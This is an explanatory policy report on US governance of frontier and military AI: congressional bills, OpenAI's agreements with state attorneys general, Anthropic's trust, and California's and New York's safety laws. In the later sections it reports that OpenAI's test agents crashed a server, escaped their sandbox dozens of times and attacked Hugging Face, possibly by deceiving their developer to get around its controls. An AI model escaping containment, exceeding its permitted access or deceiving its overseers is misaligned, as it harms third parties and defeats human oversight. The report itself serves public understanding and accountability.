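The text would also write the directive's review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish the reviews by revising the directive. But it would also require weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the department can still change on its own. The testing office could struggle with its new duties, because the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

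The firmest rule would bar the military from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023.

The text otherwise largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If it had been law in February, the Pentagon could still have demanded Claude for such weapons, but it would have had to test them first. That requirement partly addresses Amodei's objection that today's models are not reliable enough. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance, Anthropic's other concern, are less specific than those in several rival bills.

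### How the rival bills differ

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to track the location of anyone in the United States, including with data from brokers, unless a judge had issued an order for that individual or the law otherwise required it. The ban covers any use with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of such tracking, so an office that searched the location records of 200,000 phones for protesters could not excuse itself by saying it had been looking for foreign spies. That excuse might work under OpenAI's contract.

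However, Schiff's bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the same bans. Software that analyses phone records is not a weapon, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the exception covers it. A judge would probably resist that reading, because it would leave the surveillance ban with so little effect and because the bill expressly applies the ban to intelligence analysis. Congress could remove the doubt by redrafting the exception.

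For weapons, Schiff's bill would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. A drone that lost contact could not pick new targets by itself. The bill also refers to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the department could not loosen the legal standard by revising its principles. If the defense secretary could not attest that a weapon complied, the department would have to stop using it immediately. Yet the secretary's plan for fixing the weapon could include a justification for "continued use", which seems to contradict the requirement to stop.

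The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, places its strongest limit on weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. The Pentagon could not field such a weapon until its director of testing had certified that the weapon was reliable and allowed for human responsibility. The director would also have to commission independent attempts to fool or jam it. The bill has no surveillance or nuclear clause.

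Kelly's design rules are looser. They apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could build a weapon without a radio link and then argue that supervision was inappropriate given its design. The Senate committee borrowed large parts of Kelly's bill, so the effect of the human control rules could depend on the final wording of these qualifiers.

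Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, while the committee's ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate them. Under the committee's ban, a president could make that decision personally but still rely on a target list produced by AI. Schiff's bill would partly address this by requiring a human in the chain of decisions that inform the president as well as those that carry out an order. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced another bill on military AI, also separate from the Coons-Reed text.

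### What Congress has passed

The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*). MeriTalk reports that the bill's AI provisions include a programme to track and fix incidents and vulnerabilities. The House committee had also proposed a framework for deploying AI models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The incident programme may help the Pentagon learn from mistakes, but it does not forbid any use of AI. The House also voted to extend through 2031 the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic.

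In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July. Democrats blocked it over military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost, which had little to do with the AI rules. In November, negotiators were still working on a compromise between the two chambers' versions (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*). At the start of December, they had not announced a final text, and none of the new limits was law.

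Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If the current Congress runs out of time to pass the rules, Democrats could reintroduce them in a stricter form. Trump could veto the bill, but Congress overrode his veto of an earlier defence bill on 1 January 2021.

The previous year's defence act requires a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the department's models, according to LawAI, a legal research group. These duties to plan and evaluate don't determine which uses are acceptable.

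### The argument for Congress

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that Congress should set these limits instead of leaving them to negotiation between the executive and one company. He thinks a company may refuse to sell for purposes it dislikes, but the military must control the tools it buys, just as Lockheed Martin should not sell an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. In his view, only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president.

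Rozenshtein also applies the argument to a more sympathetic government. A later president might want to drop xAI if it refused to support civil rights enforcement, and should be free to do so. Some AI analysis of public information might identify real threats, and some autonomous weapons might reduce casualties. He wants Congress to make these judgments because reasonable people disagree about them.

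*Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) adds that private limits can weaken the demand for public ones. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about its plans and legislators would have felt less pressure to act. That is plausible, and the bills followed a public fight. But Anthropic's refusal started that fight, so a private limit can also draw attention to a gap in the law.

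A statute would also change what the Pentagon's existing contracts allow. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", so if Congress made it illegal to track Americans with purchased location data, the contract would no longer allow it, and OpenAI would not have to renegotiate. The same would apply to every supplier that had accepted an "any lawful use" clause. A supplier could then refuse such a request because it was illegal, a much safer position than Anthropic's in February.

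### The surveillance law of 1978

Gantt cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as the precedent. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement inside the United States. A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated and found that the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and that the NSA had for decades obtained copies of millions of telegrams entering or leaving the country.

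Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. It generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. An official who intentionally broke the rules could go to prison for up to five years, and people who had been illegally wiretapped could sue.

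Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without these orders. His administration argued that his constitutional powers and Congress's vote to use force against al-Qaeda allowed it. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, again from the *New York Times*. No official went to prison for it. In 2008 Congress changed the act to let the government target foreigners abroad without individual court orders, even when they were talking to Americans. It also gave legal immunity to telephone companies that had helped the NSA.

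The act did not stop a determined president during an emergency, but it did have some effect. Senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign in 2004 because they thought part of the programme was illegal, and Bush changed that part. The telephone companies wanted protection because the law had exposed them to expensive lawsuits. A law on military AI could create the same pressure by binding suppliers as well as the Pentagon, an option Rozenshtein also raises. A supplier that might have to pay damages would have a reason to ask questions, unless it expected Congress to protect it afterwards.

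### Who could enforce a law against the military

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Secrecy makes the injury hard to prove. In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ordered a halt to Bush's programme, but an appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the 2008 amendments on similar grounds in 2013. If the Pentagon used AI to track 200,000 phones, the owners would probably never find out.

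One Islamic charity did have evidence, because the government had accidentally given its lawyers a classified document. The charity won damages, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2012, ruling that Congress had not clearly allowed such a claim against the government itself. Congress could avoid that outcome in an AI law by stating plainly that victims can sue the United States, but neither Schiff's bill nor Kelly's does this.

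Even a plaintiff with standing might not get an injunction. Gantt expects judges to be "deeply reluctant" to stop a president from using AI in military operations. In 2008, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar in training off California, although environmental groups argued that the sonar would harm whales. The Court gave great weight to admirals' views about readiness, even though the case concerned only training, not operations.

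Judges have been more willing to limit presidential power in domestic matters. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had declined to give him that power. Courts would therefore be more likely to enforce a clear ban on domestic surveillance than a rule about weapons overseas. If a drone killed the wrong person abroad, a judge might well refuse to review the decision.

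Congress can also weaken its own rules by allowing waivers. In the sonar case, Bush had exempted the navy from one of the environmental laws at issue. The Senate's 2026 defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784*, would restrict purchases from technology companies that share security flaws with hostile countries, but the defense secretary could waive the restriction by certifying that a purchase was in the national interest. A similar waiver in a rule requiring human control of weapons would return much of the decision to the Pentagon. Requiring the president to sign each waiver, and limiting each to 30 days, would make waivers harder to use routinely.

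That leaves Congress to enforce the limits, mostly through hearings, reporting requirements and funding. The same Senate bill would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the secretary submits several documents, including a progress report due in December 2024. A secretary could tolerate that for a long time. Congress could instead refuse to fund a weapon until it passed its tests, which would be much harder to ignore. An administration can also decline to enforce a statute, as it did with the TikTok law.

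The table compares one limit, human control of lethal force, in three legal forms.

| | OpenAI's contract clause | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's text, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Human control where law, regulation or department policy requires it | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same phrase, with duties on supervision, stopping, records and testing |
| Whom it binds | OpenAI and the Pentagon | The Pentagon, whichever supplier it uses | The Pentagon, under this and later presidents |
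| Who can change it | Both parties together | The department's leaders | Congress, with the president's signature or by overriding a veto |
| Who can enforce it | OpenAI, mainly by ending the contract | Officials inside the department | Officials inside the department, Congress and, in rare cases, a court |

### The case for leaving the rules to the executive

The executive can act faster than Congress and knows more about how weapons perform. If an enemy learned to jam the radio links of American drones, a law that required constant human supervision might ground them until Congress amended it. The Pentagon could revise a directive within weeks, using classified test results that most legislators never see. Commanders also have their own reasons to want control over their weapons, since a drone that picks the wrong target may kill their troops. The Pentagon wrote its 2012 directive without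 waiting for a statute.

Legislators can also define a weapon badly. Kelly had to add a clause to protect systems that intercept incoming threats, and Schiff exempted some defences that must react before a person could approve each shot. Drafters will miss other cases, particularly those involving weapons that don't exist yet.

These are good reasons to keep testing methods and technical standards out of statutes. They are weaker reasons to let the executive decide whether a ban exists at all, because an administration that can strengthen a rule within weeks can remove it just as quickly. Speed also matters less for domestic surveillance, since an office that wants a year of Americans' location records can usually wait for a judge's approval.

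Congress could therefore write a few prohibitions into law, specify who may waive them and for how long, and leave the engineering to the Pentagon. The committee's nuclear clause comes closest to this approach. It forbids one kind of decision and would not need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

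## OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California

OpenAI was already subject to limits negotiated by the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 while the military bills were pending in Congress. One of these limits allows a committee to halt the release of a model. Neither state needed a new statute, because OpenAI had begun as a charity.

### Why the states had a say

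A charity has no owners. Its money must go to the purpose in its founding documents, but the people meant to benefit are usually too many or too scattered to check that it does. State law therefore gives an official, normally the attorney general, the power to sue if a charity's directors neglect its purpose or divert its assets.

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, benefits all of humanity. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, contrasts this purpose with the phrase "the private gain of any person" in the same founding document. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of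 Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also had a claim because OpenAI works and holds assets there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that puts the attorney general in charge of supervising such charities even if they incorporated elsewhere.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It later planned to end that control, and in October 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI dropped the plan in early May but still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition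 for Attorney General Action* (2025).

Both attorneys general also treated safety as part of the charity's legal duties. After deaths linked to ChatGPT, they wrote to OpenAI that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this, according to Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. A lawsuit from either could have long delayed the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to negotiate.

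### The safety terms

The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also holds Class N shares, which let it choose the company's directors. In return for a list of commitments, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object. California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit.

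| Term | Who can enforce it | Remedy | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | The foundation, stockholders and the attorneys general | Removal of directors by the foundation, or a court order | Amendment of the company's charter, probably with the foundation's approval |
| A committee can halt a release | The committee, the foundation and the attorneys general | The halt itself, or a court order if the company ignores it | The foundation's board, after notice to Bonta's office |
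| The foundation appoints and removes directors | The foundation and the attorneys general | New directors, or a court order | The foundation's consent, after 21 days' notice to Bonta's office |
| Notice to the attorneys general | The attorneys general | A court order | In California, written consent of both Bonta's office and the nonprofit |

The first term matters because a public benefit corporation does not have to put its mission first. In a follow-up letter during the negotiations, Not For Private Gain warned that directors would lose their duty to put the mission first unless the new charter restored it. The attorneys general obtained a charter clause that restores this duty for safety and security issues, on which directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

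A breach of that clause would be hard to prove. A director might sincerely believe that an early release serves the mission, because the revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A judge would examine what the directors had considered rather than whether the model was safe, and few directors record a financial motive in the minutes. Stockholders also have little reason to enforce a clause that requires directors to ignore stockholders' profits.

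It is also not entirely clear how well the clause is protected against amendment. The foundation must approve any change to the article of the company's charter that states the mission, but the memorandum does not specify whether the safety clause is in that article. Its list of changes that require 21 days' notice does not mention the clause either. Delaware's broader condition gives Jennings's office advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which should cover an amendment to the clause.

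The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be one of the company's directors but can attend their meetings and see the information they receive. OpenAI also promised a contract between the foundation and the company giving the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions.

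If the committee halted a model and the company's managers released it anyway, the foundation could seek an injunction under that contract, and it could replace the company's directors. Bonta could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum designates for disputes. The memorandum sets no fines, so he would presumably ask for an order that OpenAI keep its promises. But the parties to the memorandum are his office and the nonprofit, so he would mainly have to argue that the foundation had failed to use its powers over the company. An order issued after the release would still be useful if OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, because it could cut off access.

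If the committee approved a dangerous release, the agreements would not let either attorney general halt it directly. An attorney general would have to persuade a judge that directors had broken their duties.

The committee's power to halt also refers only to release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee's approval right may cover models in testing, since the committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment", but OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026.

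The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. In the memorandum, OpenAI promises that the committee "will continue" to be able to halt releases, and to give advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority. Bonta would have a good argument that abolishing the power to halt releases breaks the first promise. A smaller change, such as a stricter condition for using that power, might require only advance notice.

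The foundation keeps control only as long as it holds its special shares, and the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The board must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in the foundation's special rights. It must also pay for any experts he hires to review the proposal. The notice requirement doesn't let Bonta veto a change, so if he objected, he would have to challenge it in court under charity law.

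OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone, which makes it firmer than a safety framework. But a later attorney general could agree to end it, and the text does not require approval from a court or the legislature.

OpenAI also agreed to publish and follow the "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This promise could limit training as well as release, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

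### What OpenAI and the states have done since

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance, found no details of when or why the committee had acted. The committee predates the restructuring, so one or both of the delays it requested may too.

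OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs. If no one had, the committee could not have acted on them to prevent the attack, whatever its legal powers.

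In August OpenAI paused some training and testing because its new Astra models might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's own safety framework provides for such pauses, so the pause is weak evidence that the committee intervened.

OpenAI's head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack, and other senior safety staff also left. California's memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep a minimum number of safety staff or to explain why they leave. Bonta's office can ask about departures at its quarterly meetings with company leaders, but those meetings are private.

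The committee's members all work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the company must supply the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization", although the foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

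Not For Private Gain's term-by-term review of the agreements records no enforcement action by either state. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the attack, he relied on business-practice and public-nuisance laws that also apply to companies with no charitable parent. The memorandum left him free to use them. Those claims may also be easier to win than a claim under the charter clause, because they concern what the company did and told the public rather than what its directors had in mind.

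### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promise himself. He sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted a judge to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft could also have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit as much as $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

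On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury decided only that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims.

Whether Musk sued in time depended on when the breach happened. OpenAI said that Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits. The Daily Journal reports that the judge had twice refused to end the case over the filing deadline because the facts were in dispute.

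The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether a donor can sue over such a betrayal. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce because he had donated without conditions, but the jury did not have to decide that. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. Musk said he would appeal.

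A donor who hopes to enforce a founding promise should therefore get the conditions in writing and sue promptly. Most people affected by OpenAI's models never gave it money and can't bring such a claim. An attorney general can sue without having donated and, unlike Musk, doesn't run a competing AI company. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

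Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in this way. It relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's special shares originally let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising over time to three. The board had seven seats by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its stock market filing, states that trust-elected directors will form a majority, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

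The trust's board majority depends partly on the founders. The trust elects three directors and nominates a fourth, who can join or leave the board only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. All seven co-founders can also dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agrees, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reaches the same conclusion and considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

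OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but the filing describes no such power for the trust. Anthropic's directors must also balance safety against stockholders' interests, while OpenAI's must put those interests aside on safety questions. The trustees have the advantage that, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they don't also sit on the board of the company they are meant to check.

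### Insiders with a public official behind them

In September 2026, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also served on the company's board. A director who votes for a release at the company may therefore help decide, at the foundation, whether that vote was acceptable. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of companies that buy its products. OpenAI had until late October to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board, and had not named one by early September. A lawyer at OpenAI's operating company also signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, a smaller sign of the same overlap.

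The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the states announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The two formal delays Kolter described in his testimony are partial evidence against that view. But managers who cooperate with a short delay might resist one that would lose them the lead to a rival, and no such case is publicly known.

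Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, who later co-wrote the Senate's language on autonomous weapons, defended the deal, saying it kept a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The better defence is that the deal went further than the law at the time. Jennings and Bonta got a company that had originally wanted to end the nonprofit's control to agree that the release of a dangerous model could be halted and that its directors must disregard profit on safety. No American statute then provided for either. California had just passed a safety law for its attorney general to enforce, but it included neither provision and had not yet taken effect.

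As the critics say, insiders still make the first decision, and usually the only one. But the agreements give officials outside the company information and a legal claim that no outsider has against Anthropic's trust. Not For Private Gain similarly considers the restructuring a major loss for the public but the remaining safety powers important.

The approach would be hard to repeat at other companies. Google and Anthropic did not begin as charities and don't need an attorney general's consent to restructure. Even at OpenAI, the states had the most bargaining power before the deal closed. They may get another chance to bargain when OpenAI goes public, which its finance chief has told employees will happen in 2027 or sooner. If going public required a cut in the foundation's special rights, Bonta's office would get 21 days' notice and could threaten to sue before OpenAI received the new investors'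 money.

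## State safety laws in California and New York and the federal effort to override them

The attorneys general's agreements bind only OpenAI, but California's SB 53 covers any company that trains a large enough model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first American state law on the safety of frontier models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, a tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

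### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

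A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

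The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside testers. The act adds several other duties:

- A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results.
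- A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The default is every three months, but the company can propose another reasonable schedule.
- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
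- A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and ask for an injunction. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The act does not cover contractors, and engineers in other roles have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

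Only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest of the large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but they do not appear in the penalty clause. The act gives the attorney general no specific power to seek an injunction against a dangerous release.

### What California gave up with SB 1047

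SB 1047 would have applied before training began. It would have required developers to be able to shut a covered model down fully, and barred them from releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

The attorney general could have sought an injunction, damages and much larger penalties. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, that is $50 million, or 50 times the cap in SB 53.

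Newsom objected that SB 1047 would apply strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) recounts. He also warned of "a false sense of security" in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The objection about size also applies to SB 53, which selects models by the computing power used to train them. The larger difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers.

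Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto. Their report emphasised transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators then weakened the new bill too. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Anthropic supported the bill.

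### Rules that the companies write themselves

SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and fines it for breaking that framework, but lets the company decide most of the contents. For example, a framework might say the company will not release a model until outside evaluators have finished testing it. If the company releases the model early to beat a rival, it has broken its own rule and could owe up to $1 million. It owes nothing if it deletes the rule first and publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It can apparently apply the new version before publishing it.

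A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, much as Anthropic did in February 2026. Vague promises would also be safer for it than precise ones, as they are under the laws against deception. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February, told Fortune that the law requires little. He said a company can adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

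Even so, the act makes it harder for a company to go without a framework or ignore the one it has. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking a promise in its framework without showing that the promise deceived a customer or investor. A company that weakens its framework must also publicly explain why.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The companies have most of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Singer and colleagues want California to build on the law by strengthening independent evaluation and incident reporting.

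Their argument is convincing for testing methods, which would soon be out of date if written into a statute, but it doesn't justify letting a company choose its own minimum level of safety. The act also relies more on trust than on verification. State officials receive summaries of the companies' assessments, but the act gives them no right to enter a laboratory or test a model.

### New York's RAISE Act

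New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have given the state's attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

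Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to AI Law Wiki, the amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

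New York's final law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, but private citizens cannot (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

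A new office in the New York Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write regulations, so it could add detail to the AI law without new legislation. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules require them to report serious breaches within 72 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services has much less power under SB 53, mainly to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

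| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous release | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | The company's framework decides | The company's framework decides |
| Outside audit | Every year | The company describes how it uses outside testers | The same as SB 53 |
| Incident report | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
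| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has since adopted a similar approach.

### Investigations so far

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by the start of December 2026. When the Midas Project made its accusation in February, OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

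The July attack on Hugging Face was a more serious test, and it exposed a gap in the reporting rules. KQED explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm. The act also requires developers to report some deception by a model even if nobody is injured, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception, so the state could perhaps have argued that this exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

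California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The two claims in his November lawsuit rest on older state laws, and SB 53 expressly leaves the remedies under those laws available.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation and held both named defendants liable, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. But an injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than any such penalty, and SB 53 gives the state no equivalent remedy.

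### California's second attempt at a stricter law

Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing certain audits after that date. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that California was creating its own auditing system before national and international standards had settled.

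Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked an expert panel to consider an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

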